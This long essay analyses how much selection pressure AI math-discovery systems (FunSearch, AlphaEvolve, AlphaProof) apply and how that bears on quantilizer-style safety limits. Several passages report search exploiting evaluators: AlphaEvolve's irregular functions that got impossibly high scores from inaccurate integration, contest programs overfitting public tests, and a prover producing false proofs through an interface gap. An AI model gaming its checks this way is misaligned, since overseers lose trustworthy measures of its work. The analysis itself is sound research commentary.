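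The runs without evolution provide better evidence, because their samples were independent draws from the initial prompt. The published chart extends to 2.5 million programs. If all five runs went that far, none of their 12.5 million draws produced a full set. The probability of drawing a program that does is then below about 1 in 4 million, with 95% confidence, so finding one takes at least 22 bits of selection. The experiment sets no upper limit, so the true figure could be far higher. No comparable experiment exists for the 512-point cap set.

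### Davis's critique

Davis argued that the excitement about FunSearch was unwarranted. In his account, the language model gets no information about what problem it is working on or what the rest of the program does. It receives two functions and writes a third like them, millions of times, while the genetic algorithm alone guides the search. Even an AI with superhuman mathematical ability could not use that ability in this setup. He concluded that we can learn nothing about the model's mathematical knowledge from the results.

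The prompts probably included at least the name of the problem, so the claim that the model is never told the problem seems too strong. The cap set skeleton opens with the line "Finds large cap sets", its priority function has a comment about adding an element "to the cap set", and according to the paper, prompts keep the skeleton's general structure. But the prompts left out the code that builds and scores the set, and nobody tested whether the name made a difference.

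The developers largely agree with Davis on the main point. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the model makes little use of the problem's context, and describe it as a source of varied, valid programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". The comparison with random mutations supports this more limited role. The model's changes were hundreds of times more productive than random ones because it could write sensible code, but that is not evidence that it understood cap sets. Ellenberg observed that FunSearch did not seem to learn the standard technique of combining cap sets from lower dimensions.

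Davis and the developers disagree more about why the search worked. The developers suggest that it favours solutions with a short description. Davis objected that a brute-force program for finding the exact maximum would also be short, at about 40 lines, but would take impossibly long to run. Shortness alone therefore can't explain the result. There is still evidence that FunSearch favours regular solutions. Fewer than 1% of full-size I(12,7) sets have the rotational symmetry, but all three successful runs found one that does. The experiment does not show whether this preference came from the model, the selection of short programs or the form of the skeleton. One of the developers also told Davis that they had first tried reinforcement learning directly on the sets, without programs, and that it had not scaled to large problems.

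Davis considered the exchange between FunSearch and Ellenberg the most interesting part of the project, and gave Ellenberg 99.99% of the credit for it. The figure is rhetorical, but the human contribution was essential. FunSearch produced a symmetric set without identifying the symmetry, and the better bounds came only after people recognized it and rewrote the skeleton.

His forecast has held up less well. He judged FunSearch among the "most niche and least promising" ways of applying AI to mathematics. An update to Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023), *FunSearch*, reports that by December 2024 DeepMind had used the method in programming contests that reward the best approximate solution, and that it had outperformed the top percentile of human competitors. AlphaEvolve later extended the approach to many more problems. Wesley (2026), in *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent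 Environment*, reports new results on five problems from a group of AI agents that choose their own research directions and write proofs explaining their constructions.

### Later cap set results

Zhai and colleagues' system, X-evolve, found a 512-point cap set in three of five runs. On admissible sets, it usually got good results with fewer than 20,000 calls to the language model. The model writes programs with several adjustable parts, and a separate search tries combinations of them without calling the model again. One such program covered about 10¹⁵ combinations. Much of the search therefore happens outside the language model, and the number of calls is far smaller than the number of candidates under consideration.

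The comparison with FunSearch's 4 in 140 is also not quite fair, because X-evolve started with a hint that FunSearch didn't have. X-evolve's prompt included advice to look at how each entry relates to its neighbours and to the entry in the mirrored position, and FunSearch's winning program had depended on those mirrored pairs.

Zhai and colleagues also raised the bound on C slightly, to 2.2203. Lu (2026) has since proved a bound of 2.2292 in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*. This improves on FunSearch's bound by about four times as much as FunSearch's improved on Tyrrell's. Lu's construction uses the 512-point set, so the set did contribute to a better bound on C, although its size alone implied only 2.181.

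## AlphaEvolve: how much the evolutionary search adds

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, uses much stronger language models and needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) tested it on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. It is less clear how much of this success came from evolution. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) found that much simpler ways of sampling from a language model did about as well as an evolutionary system on many of the same problems.

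### What changed since FunSearch

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it evolves | One Python function of 10–20 lines | Whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to evaluate a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on specialized chips |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Benefit from larger models | None | Better results |
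| Contents of the prompt | Little besides earlier programs | Earlier programs, their scores and outputs, instructions, relevant papers |
| Scores per program | One | One or several |

The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes the evaluator. As in FunSearch, a model works from earlier programs in a database, but it usually edits one of them instead of writing a new version. Most candidates came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model, and the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally suggested better ones. The models also wrote instructions for their own prompts, and these instructions evolved in a separate database.

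The drop from FunSearch's millions of samples to AlphaEvolve's thousands exaggerates the reduction in search. FunSearch's programs built an object directly, but for most mathematical problems AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for one. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that one call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates. A run with 5,000 calls could examine billions of constructions, but the number of calls measures only the search over programs.

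### Multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. Each of the 16 entries in the product of two 4×4 matrices is a sum of four products, so the schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using his method once on the blocks and again to multiply the blocks themselves takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

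Methods of this kind all have the same form. Number the entries of the two matrices a₁ to a₁₆ and b₁ to b₁₆, and the entries of their product c₁ to c₁₆. The method calculates R products,

p_r = (Σ_i u_ri·a_i) × (Σ_j v_rj·b_j),

and combines them to get each entry of the answer, c_k = Σ_r w_rk·p_r. It is correct for all matrices if

Σ_r u_ri·v_rj·w_rk = T_ijk for every i, j and k,

where T_ijk is 1 if the product a_i·b_j belongs in c_k and 0 otherwise. For R = 48 there are 2,304 unknown numbers and 4,096 equations to satisfy exactly.

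Novikov and colleagues started from a standard program that picks the unknowns at random and adjusts them by gradient descent to reduce the error. AlphaEvolve rewrote this program. The evaluator scored each version by running it from many random starting points and recording the lowest R it reached and the share of starts that reached it. The share gave partial credit to programs that reached a known R more reliably. Before checking a solution, the evaluator rounded every number to the nearest integer or half-integer, so an approximate solution could not be counted as exact.

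The program that found the 48-multiplication method came from 15 successive mutations. They added random noise that fades over time, smaller starting values, a step that occasionally replaces values at random, and penalties for large numbers and for numbers far from integers or half-integers. Most of these are familiar machine learning techniques, so a model trained on a lot of code might well suggest any one of them, but writing the whole combination in one attempt would have been much harder.

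Novikov and colleagues do not report how many samples this result took, so we cannot estimate how improbable the final program was under the model. Even if we had that number, we would not know how much of the search happened in the gradient descent runs.

Humans chose the kind of numbers to search over. The published edits show that the starting program already worked with complex numbers, which the 48-multiplication method uses. Complex numbers later turned out to be unnecessary, since *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gives a method without them. It also converts AlphaEvolve's complex-valued method for multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix into one that uses only rational numbers.

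Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 54 combinations of matrix sizes. It matched the best known number of multiplications in 38, improved on it in 14 and fell short in 2. The 4×4 result came from a simple starting program, but for some other sizes the researchers got better results by first adding their own ideas to the program.

According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), when the new method is applied repeatedly to larger matrices, the number of steps grows as N^2.792, compared with about N^2.807 for Strassen's method. Theorists have proved much lower exponents, but their methods are impractical for real matrices. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve on the program that calculates such a theoretical bound. Each version of the program ran for about five hours on one graphics chip, starting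 from the best solution its parent had found. The researchers then checked the result in exact arithmetic.

### The developers' ablations

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed on two tasks, matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem (how many equal spheres can touch a central one). One version had no evolution, so every prompt contained the same initial program, and another left the problem-specific context out of the prompt. For matrix multiplication, they also tried using only a small model, evolving only the loss function, and removing the model-written instructions from the prompts.

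The complete system did best on both tasks, and Novikov and colleagues concluded that every part contributed significantly. They ran each version three times and published averaged curves without success counts, which makes it hard to tell how often a weaker version would have found a particular record. But the version without evolution differed from the complete system in little else, so the comparison is good evidence that building on earlier programs helped at DeepMind's budget.

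The test without evolution is weaker evidence against sampling in general. A model that repeatedly edits a crude starting program may do worse than one that writes its own complete solution. It is also unclear from the description whether programs in the version without evolution could still start from the best construction found so far. If they could not, the test removed two kinds of accumulated progress at once.

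### Sixty-seven problems and the experts' hints

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several and missed it in others. They concluded that it is good at finding constructions that are within reach of current mathematics but take a long time to find because they need the right combination of standard ideas. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

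Hints often decided the outcome. One problem was to make a Nikodym set as small as possible in a finite plane of q² points. For every point in the plane, such a set must contain some line through that point, except possibly the point itself. When q is a perfect square, mathematicians know how to leave out about q^1.5 points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only on the order of q·log q. For q = 101², q^1.5 is about 1.03 million and q·log q is about 94,000. When the researchers told it that the better size was possible, but not how to achieve it, it immediately found sets that left out a constant multiple of q^1.5 points, and eventually matched the known result.

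This hint contained no method, yet a construction that was very improbable without it became an ordinary result.

In other cases the experts supplied a method. A difference basis for n is a set of whole numbers such that every number from 1 to n is the difference of two of them. Mathematicians measure its efficiency by squaring its size and dividing by n, and lower is better. The record was 2.6571, and AlphaEvolve did not beat it on its own. After the researchers gave it code for generating Singer difference sets, a classical family, it reached 2.6390. On the first autocorrelation inequality, where lower is also better, AlphaEvolve had already improved the record from about 1.510 to 1.5053. It reached 1.5032 after the researchers described an optimization technique from an earlier paper.

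Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always performed much better when the user was an expert on the problem. They attributed the best results overall to combining human expertise with computation.

Conventional optimization could not easily replace AlphaEvolve on every problem. Damek Davis tried various optimization methods on the first autocorrelation inequality and failed to improve on 1.5032. On the second inequality, where higher is better, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 0.8892 to 0.8962, and Boyer and Li then reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods. Georgiev and colleagues responded by running AlphaEvolve for longer, and it reached 0.961, also using gradient-based methods along with other heuristics.

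AlphaEvolve did better at finding individual constructions than at finding general rules. In a problem about overlapping n thin triangles so that they cover as little area as possible, it beat a known construction for particular values of n within 5 to 10 evolutionary steps. When the researchers asked for a readable program that worked for every n, its first attempts were worse than the known construction for large n. It produced competitive programs only after a hint to start from that construction.

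The search also exploited errors in an evaluator, even though the evaluator was a short program rather than a neural network. In the first problem the team tried, AlphaEvolve could propose any mathematical function, and the evaluator estimated the score by numerical integration. AlphaEvolve kept producing very irregular functions that got impossibly high scores because the integration was inaccurate for them.

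Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with one that cost about 15 times less for input and 30 times less for output. On the first autocorrelation inequality, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls to beat the previous record but still cost less overall, at a few dollars in total. On Nikodym sets, it never found the most elaborate constructions. Using only the expensive model sometimes worked less well than using both, possibly because the cheap model's ideas, though usually worse, added variety.

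### Comparison with simple sampling

Gideoni and colleagues tested two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. The first, independent sampling (best-of-n), gives the model the same prompt up to 2,000 times and keeps the best program. The second, sequential sampling, generates 20 programs and then adds three of them, with their results, to the prompt for the next 20. It chooses the three at random from the programs that ran successfully, regardless of score. After ten rounds, it starts again.

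AlphaEvolve is not open source, so the study compared these methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models, the same prompts with minimal expert knowledge, and $20 of model use per problem. The models' training data ended before AlphaEvolve's results came out. The table includes AlphaEvolve's own results only for reference, because its budget is unknown and was probably much higher.

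| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
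| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | Lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn problem for triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Each count includes two problems where all three methods tied. The uncertainty inequality requires choosing only three numbers, so a tie there is weak evidence of how the methods would compare on a harder problem. Gideoni and colleagues also had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and a second run might have changed some of the close results.

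The two simple methods differ mainly in that sequential sampling shows the model earlier programs. Sequential sampling did better on four problems, independent sampling did better on two, and they tied on three. Seeing earlier programs therefore seems to help somewhat, even when the method doesn't favour the best ones.

Independent sampling also shows roughly how rare good programs are under the model, which the published AlphaEvolve results do not. It equalled or beat AlphaEvolve on the uncertainty inequality and the distance ratio with at most 2,000 draws, so programs that good probably take around 11 bits of selection or fewer under Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each program could also run its own search for up to five minutes. On the other seven problems, independent sampling fell short of AlphaEvolve, and drawing beyond the $20 limit helped only slightly.

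### Changing the problem or the prompt

Changing the formulation of a problem helped more than changing the search. The uncertainty inequality problem is to find how small a certain quantity, calculated from a function and its Fourier transform, can be. AlphaEvolve used earlier mathematicians' formulation, in which the programs choose a few coefficients of a polynomial, and lowered the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues allowed more terms in the polynomial and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. All three $20 methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

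They also made some problems harder by shrinking the set of allowed solutions. With a limit of 0.1 on each circle's radius, all three methods got stuck at a packing score of 2.514. On problems like these, people limited the result when they decided what the programs could express.

Prompts also mattered, but their effect differed between methods. ShinkaEvolve's standard circle-packing prompt includes expert advice, and with it the system found its best known packing in all three runs. With a minimal prompt, it did so in one of three. If the prompts were equally good, four successes in six runs would split this way by chance 20% of the time. The same advice made both simple methods do worse. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote it to correct their own system's particular mistakes.

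The simple methods also did well outside mathematics. On ten programming-contest problems with a limit of 50 programs each, both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling beat AIDE, an evolutionary system built for such competitions, in six. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE in only two. Programs for the machine-learning competitions almost never ran on the first attempt, so the researchers had to add a debugging step to both simple methods.

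A fourth test showed how a noisy evaluator can mislead any search. The task was to design a procedure of several model calls for answering competition mathematics questions. All the search methods chose procedures whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points on new questions. The new questions were probably harder, but the searches had also favoured procedures that had scored well by luck, because there were few test questions. Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer lost only about five points and did better than any procedure the searches had found.

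### The kissing number in 11 dimensions

The kissing number is the strongest case for AlphaEvolve in the table. In 11 dimensions, mathematicians knew how to make 592 spheres touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, while both simple methods stopped at 438. None of the 2,000 independent samples reached 593, so the chance that a single sample does is probably below 1 in 670 (at least 9.4 bits) and could be far smaller.

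Evolution alone does not explain the gap, since ShinkaEvolve is also evolutionary and reached only 402. A better language model does not explain it either, because AlphaEvolve used the older Gemini 2.0 models. (Gideoni and colleagues did, however, limit how much the newer ones could reason before answering.)

Several other differences could explain it. AlphaEvolve's budget was probably much larger, and $20 covers the language model but not the computers that run the programs. Gideoni and colleagues stopped each program after five minutes, whereas Novikov and colleagues thought it feasible to use around 100 hours of computing on a single program. The experts advising DeepMind had also helped formulate the problems.

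The scoring may also have mattered. Georgiev and colleagues describe fixing the number of spheres in advance and adding up how far they overlap, with zero meaning a valid arrangement. This score registers small improvements in an arrangement that is not yet valid, whereas a count of valid spheres stays the same until there is room for another.

DeepMind's ablation on kissing numbers is the most direct evidence that evolution contributed, because the version without evolution did worse on the same task. But it does not show whether sequential sampling with the same budget, advice and scoring would also have reached 593, and nobody has published that comparison. Gideoni and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold at much larger budgets. They cite work by Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026) in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs, at a cost of hundreds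 of dollars per experiment. But finding proofs is a different task from arranging spheres, so this does not explain the kissing number result.

### What evolution changes in the programs

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues recorded 121 runs of four open evolutionary systems, including ShinkaEvolve, to see where improvements come from (*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, 2026). Together, the runs covered six mathematical tasks and ten programming-contest problems and used five language models. Each run lasted 100 iterations.

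Few of the iterations led to the final result. The best program was typically only six edits away from the starting program in the mathematical tasks and four in the contest problems. Most of the remaining budget went into branches that contributed nothing to the best program. About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines that an earlier edit in the same lineage had deleted. Some of this repetition was not wasted effort, because common lines of code would recur anyway, but the share rose during 118 of the 121 runs.

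The most common type of edit adjusted numerical settings. Edits that changed a program's structure or made it more efficient were less common but more likely to raise its score. Edits that brought in an outside software library were the most likely to raise it, but this finding is less certain because a language model classified the edits, and outside libraries were the only category where it did not agree well with human reviewers.

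Pelleriti and colleagues also tested how repeatable the breakthroughs were. For each of 36 programs that had set a new best score in their run, they gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs were almost never identical to the original, but their median score was 76% of the original's. The chance of producing the exact program is therefore a poor measure of how improbable the breakthrough was, since many different programs could achieve part of the same gain.

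Recovering 76% of a score is far from repeating a record, because records on these problems often differ only in the third or fourth digit. Ten attempts are also too few to measure a small probability. If none of ten samples equals the original score, the true chance of a match could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The test therefore can't reliably distinguish between a breakthrough that needed two bits of selection from its prompt (a one in four chance per sample) and one that needed twenty (about one in a million).

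Much of the later progress on the mathematical tasks came from tuning numerical settings. The researchers took programs from the middle of a run and adjusted only these settings, using Bayesian optimization, which uses past results to choose the next values to try. With only 24 evaluations per program, this equalled or beat the run's final result in 13 of 15 cases. In one run, evolution ended with a score of 0.521, while a tuned intermediate program reached 0.886.

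This suggests that language models are an inefficient way to adjust numbers once a good structure exists. It does not show that the mathematical results needed little searching, because tuning is also a search. The runs were probably much shorter than AlphaEvolve's, and AlphaEvolve's programs often include their own optimizer. Its starting program for matrix multiplication could already try different numerical settings.

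On the contest problems, programs sometimes scored higher without being better. When the researchers rescored the programs on hidden tests, they found that two of the four systems had overfitted to the public tests on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its hidden-test rating fell by 1,610 points. OpenEvolve, another of the systems, gained 1,606 points on the same problem.

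### Training the model during the search

AlphaEvolve, like FunSearch, keeps the language model's weights fixed during the search, but other systems update them. EvoTune (Surina and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes the model with reinforcement learning as evolution proceeds. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) and TTT-Discover (Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2026) also train the model while it works on an open problem.

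This test-time training resembles David Wu's training of KataGo on a single Go problem. As in AlphaGo Zero's loop, training on successful results moves some of the selection from the search into the policy. It can also make the model's proposals less varied, which would be a disadvantage if early successes lead to a dead end.

To measure the benefit of fine-tuning the model during evolution, one would run the same system with its weights frozen and keep the prompt, evaluator and total cost the same. Beating AlphaEvolve's published record does not isolate that benefit, since the model, budget and expert advice may also differ. Gideoni and colleagues list ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover among the projects whose comparisons with other systems used different prompts. Novikov and colleagues thought the benefits of such fine-tuning needed more investigation at AlphaEvolve's scale. As a slower alternative,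 they suggested training the next generation of language models on what AlphaEvolve finds.

Training on the results makes a faulty evaluator more harmful. *ThetaEvolve* stresses that people must design an evaluator the model cannot exploit, and that advice in the prompt can strongly affect the outcome. If the model's weights are fixed, a program that exploits a loophole influences the search only while it remains in the database. If the system trains on that program, the model becomes more likely to write similar exploits, even after the original is gone.

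## AlphaProof: proof search and training on the problem itself

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems, also trains its model during the search, but its evaluator is much harder to exploit. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported that AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, in that year's Olympiad, a competition for school students. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, Nature, November 2025) describes the method. During the contest, AlphaProof trained on variations of the problems it was trying to solve. A proof that was very improbable at the start could therefore have become fairly likely by the time the system found it.

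### Lean and its proof checker

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A proof starts with a goal, which is the statement to prove. Commands called tactics solve a goal or replace it with simpler ones. For example, if the goal is to prove that the product of two whole numbers is zero exactly when one of them is zero, a single tactic can split it into four cases, depending on whether each number is zero. When no goals remain, Lean's core program, the kernel, checks the finished proof.

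The kernel almost never accepts a false proof, so a search can submit millions of candidates without collecting false successes. But unlike FunSearch's evaluator, it gives no partial credit, and rejects a proof with one missing step just as it rejects a worthless one.

The software around the kernel can be less reliable. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes an open-source prover modelled on AlphaProof. Its original interface did not have the kernel check every step, and the prover exploited this gap to produce 12 false proofs for problems in a standard validation set. Kripner and Straka fixed the interface, and they also run every finished proof as ordinary Lean code.

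The kernel also does not check whether a Lean statement means what its author intended. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 statements, mostly from research mathematics, whose maintainers have corrected 291 unfaithful ones. An audit of 100 statements used as a test set found 14 that did not match the original problem. Seven of these were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. Provers help to find such errors. When the maintainers inspect AlphaProof's proofs and disproofs of statements in the collection, they mostly find flaws in the statements. They use separate tools to catch proofs that change a statement's meaning by redefining something it depends on.

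### Searching over proof steps

AlphaProof treats proving as a game in which the moves are tactics. Its proof network (3 billion parameters in the version that *Formal Conjectures* tested) proposes tactics for the current goal and estimates how much of the proof remains. Kripner and Straka copied the search closely for their own prover. It repeats three steps:

1. Starting from the theorem, the program follows the most promising tactics, much as AlphaZero follows moves, until it reaches a goal that it has not explored.
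2. The network writes several tactics for that goal. Lean runs them immediately, and the program discards any that fail.
3. The network estimates how many levels of proof are still needed, and the program passes this estimate back up the tree.

If a tactic leaves several goals, the program has to prove all of them, but it can usually work on each separately. Suppose a proof has two independent parts, and the network gets each part right once in 1,000 attempts. Writing both parts together would succeed once in a million attempts, while proving them separately takes about 2,000 attempts in all.

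In Go, a search that runs long enough tries every legal move. Nobody can list every possible tactic, so a proof search can only try the ones its network samples. Kripner and Straka's prover samples six tactics at a time, so a tactic with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 0.06% chance of entering the tree. To reduce this problem, AlphaProof returns to goals it has already explored and samples new tactics for them.

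The network's estimates of progress can be wrong, as AlphaGo's were in its fourth game against Lee Sedol. In proof search, such an error can waste time or cause the system to miss a proof, but it cannot make the kernel accept an invalid one.

### Eighty million training problems

AlphaProof's network began as a pre-trained language model. According to *AlphaProof and the IMO*, a review on the blog Lemmata, the network then learned from Mathlib, Lean's main library of human-written proofs.

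Mathlib is far too small for training on AlphaZero's scale, so Google DeepMind fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* reports that the resulting collection contained 80 million formal problems. Mistranslations did little harm because a mistranslated statement can still be a useful exercise. AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them.

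Training followed AlphaZero's loop, in which the network learns to propose the steps of successful proofs and then searches again. A simple rule for selecting problems gave less weight to theorems the system could already prove reliably and to those it had repeatedly failed to prove, so training concentrated on problems near the limit of its ability. Kripner and Straka list 80,000 TPU-days for this stage and 100,000 for the translation. A TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for one day.

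Proofs found by search often contain unnecessary steps. Kripner and Straka's prover removes these before training, and in one run it shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic. One proof shrank from 30 tactics to three. A low probability for the exact proof that a search finds can therefore make the theorem look much harder for the network than it was.

### Test-time training on variations

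The main loop learns nothing from a problem that it never solves, because only successful proofs become training data. AlphaProof gets around this with test-time reinforcement learning, which applies the same loop to a single hard problem:

1. The system generates many variations of the problem. For a problem about a function f, a variation might add the assumption that f(0) = 0 or consider only whole numbers.
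2. It searches for proofs of the variations and of the original problem.
3. It trains the network on the proofs it finds, which at first are mostly for the easier variations.
4. It searches again with the updated network, and continues until it proves the original or runs out of time.

The updated weights are for that problem only.

Rute (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem*, suggested why this might work so well. When a program samples many independent proofs, it doesn't use what it learns from one attempt in the next. The branches of a tree search share the opening steps of a proof but don't learn from each other. Training changes the network that every branch uses, so a technique that works in one variation becomes more likely to be tried in all the others. David Wu's week of training KataGo on Igo Hatsuyoron 120 had the same advantage.

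Solving a problem this way takes a lot of compute. In benchmark tests, AlphaProof used 500 TPU-days per problem, so 160 problems took as much compute as the main training run. For the 244 problems in one standard test set, the total is 122,000 TPU-days.

### The 2024 Olympiad

People translated the six IMO problems into Lean by hand. Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours each. Google DeepMind's systems solved one problem within minutes and spent up to three days on the others. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, handled the geometry problem.

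| Problem | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | Solved by AlphaProof |
| 2 | Number theory | Solved by AlphaProof |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Unsolved |
| 4 | Geometry | Solved by AlphaGeometry 2, 19 seconds after receiving the translation |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Unsolved |
| 6 | Algebra | Solved by AlphaProof |

The four solutions earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Only five contestants solved Problem 6. Timothy Gowers, one of the two mathematicians who scored the solutions, was very impressed that the program could find a "non-obvious construction".

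Problems 1, 2, 5 and 6 required finding an answer before proving it. According to a passage from the Nature paper quoted in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, an online thread opened by Wieser (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model, suggested hundreds of candidate answers with the help of Python code. The correct answer was among them for all four problems. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove the candidates. Picking one of 500 equally likely answers takes about nine bits of selection, so this step was a small part of the search.

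Gemini found the answer to Problem 5, so the failure came at the proof stage. The problem asks how quickly a snail can be sure of crossing a grid of hidden monsters. *AlphaProof and the IMO* reports that the team needed more than a day just to express it in Lean.

### Could search alone have solved Problem 6?

Problem 6 concerns functions f from the rational numbers to the rational numbers. For every x and y, at least one of two equations must hold: f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y). The task is to find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take for any one such function, and the answer is two. The function f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down, reaches two because the sum is 0 when r is a whole number and −2 otherwise. It is harder to prove that no such function gives more than two values.

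Human solutions first establish general facts, such as that f never gives the same output for two different inputs, and then build on them. According to *AlphaProof and the IMO*, AlphaProof seems to have proved nothing general about f. It applied the two equations repeatedly and worked through a very long list of cases.

A proof like that can be extremely improbable even if every step is ordinary. If it took 50 tactics and the network gave each one a probability of 30%, the network would write the whole proof in about one of every 10²⁶ attempts, or 87 bits. Tree search doesn't need that many attempts, because it can keep a promising partial proof and extend it. But Lean only confirms that each step is valid, so the search still depends on the network to estimate which partial proofs are likely to lead to a complete one.

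Problem 2 asks for which positive whole numbers a and b the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a eventually stops changing as n grows. The solution depends on one idea, which is to consider remainders on division by ab + 1. The reviewer tried about a dozen samples from the language models o4-mini-high and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none solved the problem. With a hint to use ab + 1, o4-mini-high produced a valid informal proof. This suggests that, at least for o4-mini-high, a solution was improbable mostly because the model was unlikely to think of using ab + 1. But a dozen failures are compatible with a success rate of about 20%, so the idea may not have been very rare.

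*Formal Conjectures* tested a slightly improved AlphaProof without any training on the target problem. Half of the 100 test statements were research problems that mathematicians had already solved, and most of the others were simpler checks. Averaged over ten runs, AlphaProof proved 43.1% of the statements with 1,000 simulations and 48.7% with 16,000, a gain of about six statements, or 1.4 for each doubling of the search.

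Repeating the search would also have added little. The number of problems solved had a standard deviation of only about one across runs. If n problems each had an even chance of being solved, and the rest were certain to be either solved or missed, the standard deviation would be √n/2, so the observed value corresponds to three to six such problems. AlphaProof must have solved most of the others either nearly every time or very rarely.

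*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reports that AlphaProof solved 56.1% of PutnamBench, a set of problems from a North American university competition, using test-time training at 500 TPU-days per problem. That figure is not comparable with the 48.7%, because the problems are different.

According to Google DeepMind's announcement, AlphaProof kept training on variations of Problem 6 until it found a full solution. The announcement doesn't include the comparison that would settle the question, which is how the original network would have done with the same time and hardware. Thomas Hubert, who helped lead the project, has suggested that test-time training was crucial, and the small gains from longer searches on *Formal Conjectures* make this plausible. However, a long proof by cases may suit tree search unusually well, and three days on Google DeepMind's hardware probably allowed far more than 16,000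 simulations. Without the training on variations, the original policy might still have found the proof eventually, but probably not within three days.

### The base policy changes during the search

If training on variations doubled the network's probability for each of the 50 tactics in the earlier example, from 30% to 60%, the whole proof would become 2⁵⁰ times as likely, and its improbability would fall from 87 bits to 37. Training would have moved the other 50 bits from the search into the policy. Counting only the simulations in the final, successful search would leave out all the searching done on the variations.

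How improbable the proof was therefore depends on the stage of training. The network presumably gave it a higher probability after training on 80 million problems than after learning from Mathlib alone, and a higher one still after adapting to this problem. By the end, the proof may have been a fairly ordinary output.

A quantilizer based on the adapted network would have the same problem as one based on KataGo's policy, because its guarantee would no longer refer to behaviour that its designers had reason to trust. With q = 0.01, it could produce the proof up to 100 × 2⁵⁰ times as often as the original network would. To keep the original guarantee, the designers would have to count the training as part of the optimization and limit the total.

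### Formal provers in 2026

The strongest current systems are typically agents built on general language models, according to Aarhus University, which has a mathematician who worked on AlphaProof's successor. These models have also proved many new theorems in 2026, including those in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

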